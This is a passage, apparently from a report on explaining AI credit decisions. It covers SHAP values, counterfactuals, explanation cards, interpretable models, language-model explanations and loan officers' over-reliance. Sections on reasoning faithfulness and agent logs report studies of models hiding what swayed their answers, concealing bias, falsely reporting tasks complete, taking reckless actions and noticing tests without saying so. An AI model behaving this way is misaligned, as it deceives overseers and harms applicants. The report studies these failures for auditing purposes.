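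No background is neutral. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) also warns that, for tabular data generally, using zeros, means or medians as the background can fundamentally change the attributions. The most useful advice, from *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021), is to choose the background according to the comparison the reader wants to make. An officer who wonders why a score is unusually low needs a comparison with the general population, while an applicant who wants to know what approved customers have that they lack needs a comparison with those customers. The chart should name the comparison group. Even with the same group, the numbers may vary a little, because the software often draws a sample from it, and different samples can produce different explanations of the same score, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes.

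### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual avoids the question of a background altogether. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find one by keeping the model fixed and varying the applicant. The layer looks for a changed row *x′* that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where *y′* is the score it wants to reach, *d* is the distance between the changed row and the real one, and λ sets how much missing the target counts. The layer raises λ step by step until the new score is close enough to the target. It also repeats the search from several random starting points, which may produce several different counterfactuals.

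The distance *d* largely determines the advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, which is impossible on a four-point scale. The grade average covers a much smaller range than the exam score, so even a huge change in it added little to the distance. After rescaling, the same student needed a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34 instead of 18. They recommend starting with a distance that divides each feature's absolute change by how much that feature typically varies, then adds up the results. Counterfactuals found this way also tend to change only a few features, which makes them easier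 to read.

Wachter and colleagues' original search also set race to values such as 0.3, so they had to force it to be 0 or 1. A credit layer needs similar restrictions, for example to stop it from advising people to become younger. It may also need a different search method. Their method follows the model's slope, but the output of a model made of decision trees changes in steps and has no useful slope. Günther and colleagues, for instance, used a genetic algorithm for the decision tree in their work on explanation cards.

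In the two-feature example, gaining savings is the only change that works. It brings the applicant's score to 80, whereas losing the stable income lowers the score to 30, or to 40 if the applicant also gains savings.

A counterfactual shows that this version of the model would approve the loan for a person whose data exactly matched the changed row. In the law school data, the restricted search always changed black students' race to white, which was good evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part, and the same is true of any other feature.

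### When SHAP charts follow the model and when they mislead

Analysts often plot the SHAP values of many applicants against the feature itself. If the values for savings rise with savings, it is natural to conclude that more savings would raise a given applicant's score. That is correct if the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

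In that case, a feature's SHAP value is its own function minus that function's average over the background. Without the interaction term, the example becomes 30 + 20I + 10S. With the whole population as the background, the SHAP value for savings is −5 for people without savings and +5 for people with them. The difference is 10, the amount savings add to the score. With approved customers as the background, the values are −10 and 0, so the difference is still 10. Changing the background shifts all of a feature's SHAP values by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change.

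With the interaction term back in the model, the chart and the score no longer agree. These are the values against the whole population.

| | Savings' SHAP value without savings | With savings | Rise in the chart | Rise in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable income | −12.5 | +12.5 | 25 | 30 |
| No stable income | −7.5 | +7.5 | 15 | 10 |

The missing 5 points in the first row are in the income chart, where the SHAP value for income rises from 12.5 to 17.5 when this applicant gains savings, although the income has not changed. In any model with two features, changing one feature shifts its SHAP value by an amount halfway between the effect on the applicant's score and the average effect across the background data. The SHAP value can therefore move in the opposite direction to the applicant's score. If savings lowered one applicant's score by 10 but raised scores by 20 on average, the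 SHAP value for savings would still rise by 5.

This also happens in trained models. Günther and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on heart disease data and plotted age's SHAP values for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The values rose with age, but when the researchers raised that one patient's age and changed nothing else, the predicted risk fell.

The oldest account of Sudjianto and Burakov's overdue applicant was more than 24 years old, yet the age of the credit file counted clearly towards refusal when they used the random comparison group. They had built an interaction into the simulation under which a young file lowers the risk of people who use much of their available credit. An officer who concluded from the chart that the model penalises long credit histories would be wrong about most applicants with low credit use.

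### What "informative" means

Some of these problems disappear if the reader knows enough about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) work out how much the reader needs to know in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They first released the paper in 2025 as *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, which summarizes the result.

They treat an explanation as a way to narrow down which model the bank might be using. Let *F* be the set of models that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees, and let *x₀* be the applicant. The score and then the explanation each rule out some of them:

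A = all models in F that give x₀ the same score as f

B = all models in A that also give x₀ the same explanation

Now draw a random sample *Z* of *n* other people. Write A(Z) for all the lists of scores that models in A could give them, and B(Z) for the lists that models in B could give them. The explanation is informative if

Pr[ B(Z) ⊊ A(Z) ] > 0

for large enough samples. In words, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a set of scores for other people that the applicant's own score had left possible. If it never does, the reader has learned nothing definite about how the model treats anyone else, or how it would treat the same applicant after a change in circumstances.

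Günther and colleagues prove the following results for the main types of explanation. They class LIME as one of the methods that in practice compute a variant of the model's slope.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is | Informative if the reader knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the applicant | Differentiable | The slope is limited and changes gradually |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one for each feature | The tree has a limited depth |
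| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has a limited depth |
| Closest possible counterfactual | (Informative for all of these) | No further knowledge needed |

The proof for SHAP relies on the fact that an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of rows that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A tree of unlimited depth can isolate each person in the sample in a region so small that it contains no such row, and can then give these people any scores without changing the applicant's SHAP values. Additivity alone does not prevent this. It stops features from interfering with one another, but the function for a single feature can still jump up and down between one value and the next.

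The closest counterfactual is different because it shows that nobody nearer to the applicant than that point gets the other decision. But practical search methods do not guarantee that they have found the closest one. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative for the complex models in the table, so a vendor cannot solve the problem by showing the bank more SHAP charts.

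This standard is strict because it counts only conclusions that are certain. A bank might reasonably assume that its vendor's model does not vary wildly from one applicant to the next, and Günther and colleagues leave open what a reader could conclude with high probability from many explanations. They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs. The theorem for SHAP assumes that features vary continuously, so that two people almost never share an exact value, but real credit files contain many yes-or-no fields.

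The standard is lenient because ruling out a single possibility is enough, and the two-feature example shows how little information that can require. Suppose the reader knows that the model has only those two yes-or-no features and that the background is the whole population. The SHAP values of +12.5 and −12.5 are then informative because they imply that people with both features score exactly 50 points more than people with neither. But a different credit model, though a strange one, would produce the same score and SHAP values for this applicant. It gives 5 points to people with neither feature, 90 to those with savings alone, 50 to those with income alone and 55 to those with both. Under that model, the applicant could acquire savings and still be 5 points short.

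A limit on depth also doesn't help much with the models that lenders are likely to buy. A boosted model with 100 trees of depth 3 is equivalent to a single tree with a depth of up to 300. The proof that SHAP is informative for trees of depth *K* relies on samples of more than 2^*K* people, which for a depth of 300 is far more than have ever lived. The vendor therefore has to supply some other fact about how such a model behaves.

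### Explanation cards

Explanation cards are meant to supply such facts. The most important one for a counterfactual is its region of stability, a range of values around it within which everyone gets the loan. Formally, the counterfactual lies between lower limits *l* and upper limits *u*, and f(x) ≥ t for every *x* between *l* and *u*. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a region is informative even if the model is otherwise an arbitrary continuous function.

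Their example of a loan card uses a decision tree trained on German credit data from the time of the Deutschmark. The advice on the card, for a refused applicant with no savings, is to open a savings account with 100 DM. According to the card, this advice also holds for any larger amount, regardless of housing and other loans, but only as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. A change of job or in the number of dependants may also alter the decision. The card also shows that similar applicants younger than 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings would get the same refusal and advice.

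The condition about the checking account shows why the card is useful. Someone putting their finances in order might well open a checking account, and the bare counterfactual doesn't indicate that this could undo the benefit. A card for the two-feature example would contain a similar warning that savings are enough for a loan only while income stays stable, because someone with savings but no stable income scores 40. Neither of the two SHAP explanations shows this.

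The SHAP card is designed to let a doctor check whether the chart of SHAP values follows the model. For each of the 50 patients most similar to the one in question, the software varies one feature, such as age, and records how the prediction changes. The card shows the largest and smallest changes as dotted lines around the SHAP values. The doctor can read the chart as a rough guide to what the model would predict at another age if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart.

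The region of stability may be so small that no real person could stay inside it, in which case a card mainly shows that the advice is fragile. The card also describes only one version of the model, so an applicant who spends two years saving may find that the bank has since replaced that version.

A more serious practical problem is that Günther and colleagues demonstrated the loan card on a single decision tree, where the software can read the region directly from the branch that leads to the approval. Finding a region that is certain to contain no refusals is harder for a boosted model with hundreds of trees. A bank that can only send test queries cannot be certain without further assumptions, because a refusal could lie between any two points it has tested. The vendor is therefore much better placed than the bank to produce cards.

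It is also unknown whether the cards help people. Günther and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test how people interpret ordinary explanations and whether cards reduce their mistakes. The loan card is four paragraphs long, and some applicants may read only the first.

### Using a model that needs no layer

If explanations are reliable only for models that the reader knows to be simple, the bank might do better to use a simple model and show it to people directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for this in 2019, before these theorems existed. According to *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026), Rudin objected that post-hoc explanations are unstable and often unfaithful to the model, and that they offer no formal guarantee of accountability. She proposed using interpretable models instead for high-stakes decisions.

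The two-feature model shows what the bank would gain. Its four possible scores fit into a four-line table, and an officer can see from it, without anyone choosing a background dataset, that savings would raise the applicant's score from 50 to 80. Even Lundberg and Lee, who invented SHAP, wrote that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

Realistic credit models need more features, and the most common interpretable design for them is the generalised additive model. It learns one curve for each feature and adds up the results, so the bank can print every curve. Explainable boosting machines, which Microsoft developed, learn these curves with boosted trees. Some designs also add a few selected interactions between features, such as the extra points for having both income and savings, which the bank could show in a small table.

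For data in rows and columns, which is what lenders mostly have, recent evidence suggests that interpretable models are often only slightly less accurate than black-box models, though the loss depends heavily on the dataset and the method. Lower accuracy is the usual objection to interpretable models. The appliedAI Institute's guide *Explainability* gives accuracy and computing performance as reasons why black-box models are sometimes preferable.

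*XNNTab* (2025) has the clearest figures. It compares black-box and interpretable models on seven datasets using macro F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight. XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, beat the researchers' own interpretable neural network on six of the seven datasets, by 0.02 or less on five and by 0.064 on the sixth. Older methods were much less consistent. Logistic regression, the basis of conventional credit scorecards, was only 0.015 behind XGBoost on one dataset but scored 0.358 against 0.974 on another. The researchers had an interest in a good result for their own network, and they did not include explainable boosting machines in the comparison.

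*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) cites earlier work for the claim that explainable boosting machines are about as accurate as XGBoost and random forests. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines were among the best, and a dataset's characteristics were a good guide to which method would do well. It was harder to predict which method would do well at sorting cases into classes, such as default and repayment. A lender therefore can't rely on average results from the literature and should have the candidate methods tested on its own loans.

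Interpretable models also have limits. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that nobody can understand a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if every weight is visible. A readable model also does not determine which reason for a refusal was most important. In the additive version of the example, the applicant's stable income is worth +10 compared with the whole population and 0 compared with approved customers. The bank still has to choose a comparison group before it can rank the reasons, although anyone can now check the result against the curves.

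A different reply to Rudin is that many deployers cannot choose the kind of model they use, because they buy a finished product and the vendor has already decided. Leonelli argues that the choice between an interpretable model and a black box is no longer available in many domains, but means those that now depend on large language models, which no one can replace with a decision tree. For credit scoring from tabular data, by contrast, an interpretable model is technically available, but deployers are limited by what vendors sell and what the contract allows.

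The reply is therefore a good defence for a bank already tied to a black-box product, but a weak one for the vendor that built it or for a bank that has yet to sign a contract. Before signing, a bank can ask each vendor to train an explainable boosting machine on the same data and report how much less accurate it is than the black box. If the loss is negligible, the vendor should have to justify selling the black box. If it is large, the bank has a reason to accept a post-hoc layer, and should ask for the background dataset and regions of stability as part of the purchase.

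## Explanations written by language models

Many applicants and some loan officers will find a SHAP chart hard to read, so a vendor may instead offer written explanations, which a language model can produce fluently in seconds. How far the bank can rely on these explanations depends on what information the language model was given and whether it made the decision itself.

### Four products sold as explanations

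| Product | What it records | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text, or "chain of thought" | What a language model writes before its answer | It may omit something that changed the answer, and the customer may get only a summary of it |
| Reasons on request | The model's reply when someone asks why it gave an answer | The model composes a new text, which may justify the answer without describing how it arose |
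| Prose summary of SHAP values | A rewritten table of feature scores | The language model may change, drop or add claims, and the table itself may mislead |
| Agent log | The steps and tool calls of a language model working through a task | It shows what the agent opened but not what influenced it, and the agent's own notes may be false |

In the bank's case, a separate credit model computes the score, so a language model can explain the score only if it has a source of information about it, such as a table of SHAP values. The language model's reasoning text or agent log describes the decision only if the language model assesses the application itself, for example by reading bank statements and recommending an outcome.

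### Whether reasoning text names what changed the answer

To test reasoning text, researchers usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful text should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They planted cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, that swayed the models but didn't appear in their reasoning. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a similar test with six types of hint on models trained to reason at length, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

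*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the reasoning text acknowledged them in about 70% of those. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it poorly. It also varied with the type of hint, at 79% for a leaked answer key but only 36% for a reminder of the model's supposed earlier answer.

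In a rougher keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A bank that stores only the final answers would lose most of these references. Even a reference is weaker evidence than it looks. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, distinguishes acknowledgment (related keywords appear in the text) from faithfulness.

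A Redwood Research post, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, reran Anthropic's test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 from 2026. Anthropic had written in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models, that recent Claude models followed the test's hints too rarely for it to be informative. The post found that every model still followed some hints, and that the GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most other models and rarely mentioned them.

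All thirty models were also less faithful when the hint was correct, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arose because models sometimes find the right answer unaided, but 19 points remained after the researchers excluded questions a model could sometimes solve without the hint. An auditor who reads the reasoning only for decisions that turned out badly could therefore overestimate how faithful it is.

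The percentages are hard to compare across studies. Young used more explicit hints and a different judge, and measured 75% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure. The Redwood post could not reproduce Anthropic's figure either, and found that an older judge model rated the same transcripts as much less faithful than a newer one did.

Hints are artificial, but preferences that a model acquired in training can have similar effects. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's median estimate when the prompt didn't mention donations, so an unaffected model would give an estimate on the good-cause side half the time. Claude Opus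 4.8 did so about 90% of the time and GPT-5.6 about 58%.

Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the bet. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate step by step from 54 million to 36 million, below the 40 million threshold, while insisting that it was giving an honest figure. Qwen and Gemini models more often wrote that they were aiming for the good cause.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. Each model saw two versions of an application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion. The paper reported a hidden influence if the change shifted approvals significantly and the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

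Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that differed between two versions of an application. In one pair, its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and acceptable in the other. Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points, and three favoured applicants whose applications suggested better English.

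These models date from 2025, the effects are small, and some of the paired applications may have differed in other ways. The method also finds only influences that another language model proposed. But in most of the flipped decisions, a loan officer reading Claude's reasoning would have found a financial argument and no sign that religion mattered. This omission is serious for a bank that must avoid discrimination, even if the effect is only 3.7 points.

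### Reasons a model gives for its own answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They judge an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In their experiment, 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered questions such as whether a person earns more than $50,000, and explained each answer either before or after giving it. Five predictor models then guessed how the same model would answer for someone who differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

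gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 84%, the gain is 0.2, because they remove a fifth of the errors. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, and the researchers reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning text in place of the explanations.

The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own criteria that an outsider lacks. When an explanation layer shows a language model a loan application and the credit model's refusal, then asks it for the reasons, the language model is an outsider and can only guess.

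However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading: all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve and explained that it would avoid taking action when equal numbers of people were at risk. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians, it swerved. Although this example involved sex, features such as sex and race were mostly not the problem. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation.

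Both sets of results can be true because an explanation can convey the main criteria, such as income and debt, but omit a small influence, such as religion. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) looks for such gaps by comparing the concepts that most affect a model's answers with those its explanations mention. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), all tests of faithfulness are proxies, and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. A vendor that advertises "faithful" explanations should therefore say which test it used.

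### Turning SHAP values into prose

If the bank uses a conventional credit model, it will most likely use a language model to rewrite SHAP values as sentences. These sentences are easier to check because software can compare them with the original SHAP values.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, did this for credit, employment and education decisions. They trained a conventional model on each of four datasets and computed SHAP values for 100 rejected people in each. Five language models then explained the three most influential features to each person. For the German credit data, the table shows how often the language models correctly gave a feature's value, its direction (whether it counted for or against the applicant) and its rank.

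| Language model | Value correct | Direction correct | Rank correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

The two cheapest models did worst on direction, and a vendor that writes thousands of explanations has a reason to choose a cheap model. In 86% of the direction errors across all four datasets, the language model presented something that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the rejection. For example, having no checking account helps applicants in the German data but sounds like a weakness, and GPT-4o mini never described it correctly. An applicant who believed the explanation might open an account, which is what the loan card by Günther and colleagues warned against.

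Language models also invented problems. For a third of the rejected students, all three main features counted in their favour, so none of them explained the rejection. In these cases, both Mistral models described strengths as risks, for example by writing that the records of students who had never failed a class showed past "challenges".

Such errors can affect some groups more than others. In the employment data, GPT-4o mini nearly always reversed the effect of having one to five years' experience, and more women than men had that much experience. As a result, its explanations got the direction of the most important feature's effect right for 70% of men but only 37% of women. Hiding gender from the language model did not solve this, because the error came from the years of experience.

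Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided these errors, but its explanations to law school applicants differed by race. When the prompt disclosed race, it included a statement that race and gender had played no part in 38% of explanations to non-white applicants, compared with 12% of those to white applicants. The disclaimers took up space within a 250-word limit, so non-white applicants got less explanation of other features.

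Omissions were less common. Even the weakest models mentioned more than 90% of the top three features. *NEURON* (2026) reports that its clinical system's summaries covered 94.2% of the total SHAP weight and scored much better than raw SHAP values on a measure of how well they help people make sense of a result. But if the prompt contains only three SHAP values, the rest have already been left out, and comparing the summary with the prompt will not reveal this.

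Software can correct many of the errors before anyone reads the text. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) started with 100 summaries, deliberately taken from the worst of four runs. One language model extracted each feature's value, direction and rank from a summary, ordinary code compared them with the SHAP table, and the model that wrote the summary revised it wherever they differed. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both the writing and the extracting, the number of summaries with reported errors fell from 30 to 3. Some of the reported errors were mistakes by the extracting model.

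When He and Martens added another language model to improve the flow of the text, 28 summaries still had errors at the end of the process. Its suggested edits sometimes reversed a feature's effect because the true effect went against common sense. Vendors will want their explanations to read well, so they should run the comparison after the last stylistic edit.

This check covers only value, direction and rank. It will not catch a summary that adds that long experience "shows commitment", a claim the SHAP values cannot support because they contain nothing about why a feature matters. The check also does not test whether the SHAP table is a good explanation. A sentence can match the table and still mislead an applicant who thinks a SHAP value is the number of points their score would change if they changed that feature.

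### What an agent's log shows

Suppose the bank uses an agent to prepare loan files. The agent fetches payslips, queries a credit register, calculates a debt ratio and recommends an outcome. The surrounding software logs the tool calls, such as a query to the register and the reply, and the language model writes notes in the same log, such as "income verified".

The notes can be false. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026), a proposal for more accountable systems, cites, among other failures, agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the system contradicted them. An auditor should therefore look for the tool call behind each note. For example, the note "income verified" is unsupported if the log contains no payslip request.

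Even an accurate log of tool calls doesn't show how the information an agent read affected its decision. Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to grade answers stored in a file. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to different models. Every agent gave higher marks to answers attributed to more capable models, and the agents' reports mostly gave no sign of this. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. A log would show that the agent had opened the file, but not that the names in it had changed the marks. Similarly, a loan agent's log can show that it read a bank statement, but not which line influenced its decision.

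### What the inside of the model could add

Interpretability researchers look for the causes of an output in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect whether the activations contain certain information. A probe might detect that a model has inferred an applicant's religion from a name. That alone would not show that the model used the information, so researchers also change the relevant activations and see whether the answer changes. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, earlier work of this kind confirmed that internal representations of demographic traits drive biases similar to those in their own study.

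An attribution graph traces how internal features influence one another as the model produces an answer. It could show whether religion contributed to a refusal even if the reasoning text mentioned only debt. Researchers build these graphs with simplified components that imitate parts of the model, so a graph is an approximation that needs testing.

Developers already examine a model's internals as well as the text it writes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a system card that also covers the related model Mythos 5, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Analysis of its internals indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. Anthropic also found signs that the model recognised it was being tested, or reasoned about being graded, without always stating this in its text. The card describes the model's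 reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

A bank usually cannot repeat such an analysis, because probes and attribution graphs require the language model's activations. The bank reaches the model through an API that accepts and returns text, and often only through the vendor's product. The vendor often cannot access the activations either, because it rents the model from a developer.

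Deployers may not even be able to see the reasoning text, because the newer Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models in the Redwood post provide only a summary of it. Betley and colleagues compared summaries with the raw text for Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the summaries appeared more faithful than the raw text. The summaries sometimes left out the model's claims to be honest, and sometimes presented the bet as an influence when the raw text did not. A bank that tests only summaries is therefore partly testing the software that produces them.

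If the bank or vendor runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, it can keep the raw reasoning and inspect the activations, but it will need specialists to interpret them. With only API access, it can still change one detail of an application and see whether the decision changes, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

### Whether an explanation should be a record of the reasoning

Seck argues that an explanation of an institutional decision must record the reasoning as it occurred, and cites the AI Act's logging rules as one reason. Those rules support monitoring once a system is on the market, but do not themselves set this standard for explanations. The argument still has some force, because anyone who writes reasons after a decision can fit them to the result.

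Seck's proposed system divides a decision into typed steps, such as retrieving evidence and checking rules, and stores each step's output in a ledger that reveals later tampering. It decided 10 of 11 insurance appeals correctly, while two simpler agent designs decided 6 and 5 correctly. The test was very small. It measured whether decisions were right and whether errors reached a human reviewer, but not whether the recorded reasons had produced the decisions.

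Experiments on reasoning text suggest that recording an explanation before the answer might not make it reliable. Reasoning text meets Seck's condition on timing because it is written before the answer, yet in about 30% of Young's cases it contained no acknowledgement of the hint. A tamper-proof ledger would preserve Claude Sonnet 4's financial argument word for word, but the argument would still omit religion. An explanation produced after the answer can also be reliable. For example, the bank can confirm a counterfactual by running the credit model on the changed application.

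A record is certain to be faithful only if the recorded steps compute the decision. Leonelli proposes doing this with a Bayesian network, a graph of variables and the probabilities that link them. The network computes the decision, while a language model only translates documents into the network's variables and puts the result into words. The applicant could then challenge a particular variable or link.

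The translation remains a weak point, and Leonelli describes it as unsolved. If the language model enters a temporary job as permanent, the network's reasoning will be faithful but based on a false fact. The final wording can also contain the same kinds of errors as a SHAP summary.

Software can already produce a complete record of an ordinary credit model's computation. For a boosted model with hundreds of trees, it can list every branch that an applicant's data followed and the points added at the end of each tree. The list would be faithful, and an auditor could use it to reproduce the score. But it would be almost useless to a loan officer with a few minutes to decide, who needs a shorter account and some evidence that it still means the same thing.

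## Whether explanations help people oversee the system

A short, faithful explanation helps oversight only if the loan officer makes better decisions with it. To meet the aim of Article 14, officers should accept the model's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Researchers have tested many times whether explanations help people do this, and they usually find that people who see an explanation accept more of the AI's recommendations, including the wrong ones.

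### How to measure oversight

Researchers call this ability appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how they measure it, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Automation bias is a common cause of over-reliance. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military attributed this bias to how people divide their limited attention. People are most likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about, like a loan officer with a long queue.

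Suppose a bank officer must approve or refuse 100 applications, and the model is right about 80 of them. The table uses invented numbers to compare the officer's decisions with and without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 12 | 17 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 8 | 3 |
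| Right decisions (of 100) | 80 | 81 |
| Share of the model's errors caught | 40% | 15% |

With explanations, the officer catches 3 errors instead of 8 and makes 80 right decisions, the same number as an officer who accepted every output without reading the file would have made. A vendor could still truthfully advertise that explanations made the officer more accurate.

The small gain depends on the model staying accurate. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are correct, *a* the share of correct outputs the officer accepts, and *c* the share of wrong outputs the officer catches. The share of right decisions is then

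p × a + (1 − p) × c

Explanations raise *a* from 0.9 to 0.975 and lower *c* from 0.4 to 0.15. If the model deteriorates until only 60% of its outputs are correct, and the officer keeps the same habits, 70% of decisions are right without explanations and 64.5% with them. Explanations reduce the share of right decisions whenever the model's accuracy is below about 77%. The loss of scrutiny therefore does the most harm when the model is failing, which is when the bank most needs an overseer.

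A bank should therefore ask for separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong outputs. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts how often people accepted or overrode advice when it was right and when it was wrong. Some experiments also ask people for a decision before they see the advice, so researchers can measure how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who were right resist wrong advice.

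Wrong outputs are harder to identify in lending. If a model gives a customer a 5% chance of default and the customer defaults, the approval may still have been reasonable. The bank can measure how well reviewers catch errors more reliably on files with a known fault, such as a mistyped income, which an auditor can plant.

### Charts, highlights and readable formulas

Several early studies seemed to show that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone would have done better still, so people could improve just by deferring to it more. In one of these studies, on loan defaults, people helped by the AI closed only about two thirds of the performance gap between unaided people and the AI.

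Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that always following the AI would not improve accuracy. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation consisted of highlighted words, which LIME chose in some groups.

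On beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw the words behind the recommendation reached 88%. Adding explanations to the recommendation and confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks (beer reviews, book reviews and LSAT questions). For beer reviews and LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, it helped people correct the AI's errors, perhaps because most of those errors were easy to spot.

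Buying a model simple enough to read may not solve the problem for a bank. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone saw the same predicted prices, but only some saw the formula behind them. Seeing a two-feature formula made people better at guessing what the model would predict, but no more likely to follow it on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates.

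The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not, even though the formula showed the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a note that pointed out unusual apartments, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. A line saying that few past applicants resembled this one might help a loan officer more than the formula would.

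This result weakens the assumption that an officer working through a queue will find the bathroom problem. An auditor or a developer with a week to study the formula can still find it, so there is still a case for interpretable models.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, varied how people received the explanation. They showed 199 participants pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it, with help from a simulated AI that recognised the ingredient 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people who worked without it.

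Three other designs made people think before they saw the AI's answer, by having them decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for it. With these designs, people found the right ingredient on 27% of the meals the AI got wrong, and accepted its mistake on 48% instead of 64%. No group saw the AI's answers without explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations made people's decisions worse, but they clearly did not protect people from the AI's errors.

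Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and participants who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its wrong answers about the ingredient. A bank that chooses its explanation layer by asking officers which screen they like could easily choose one that does less to reduce over-reliance.

### What the averages across studies show

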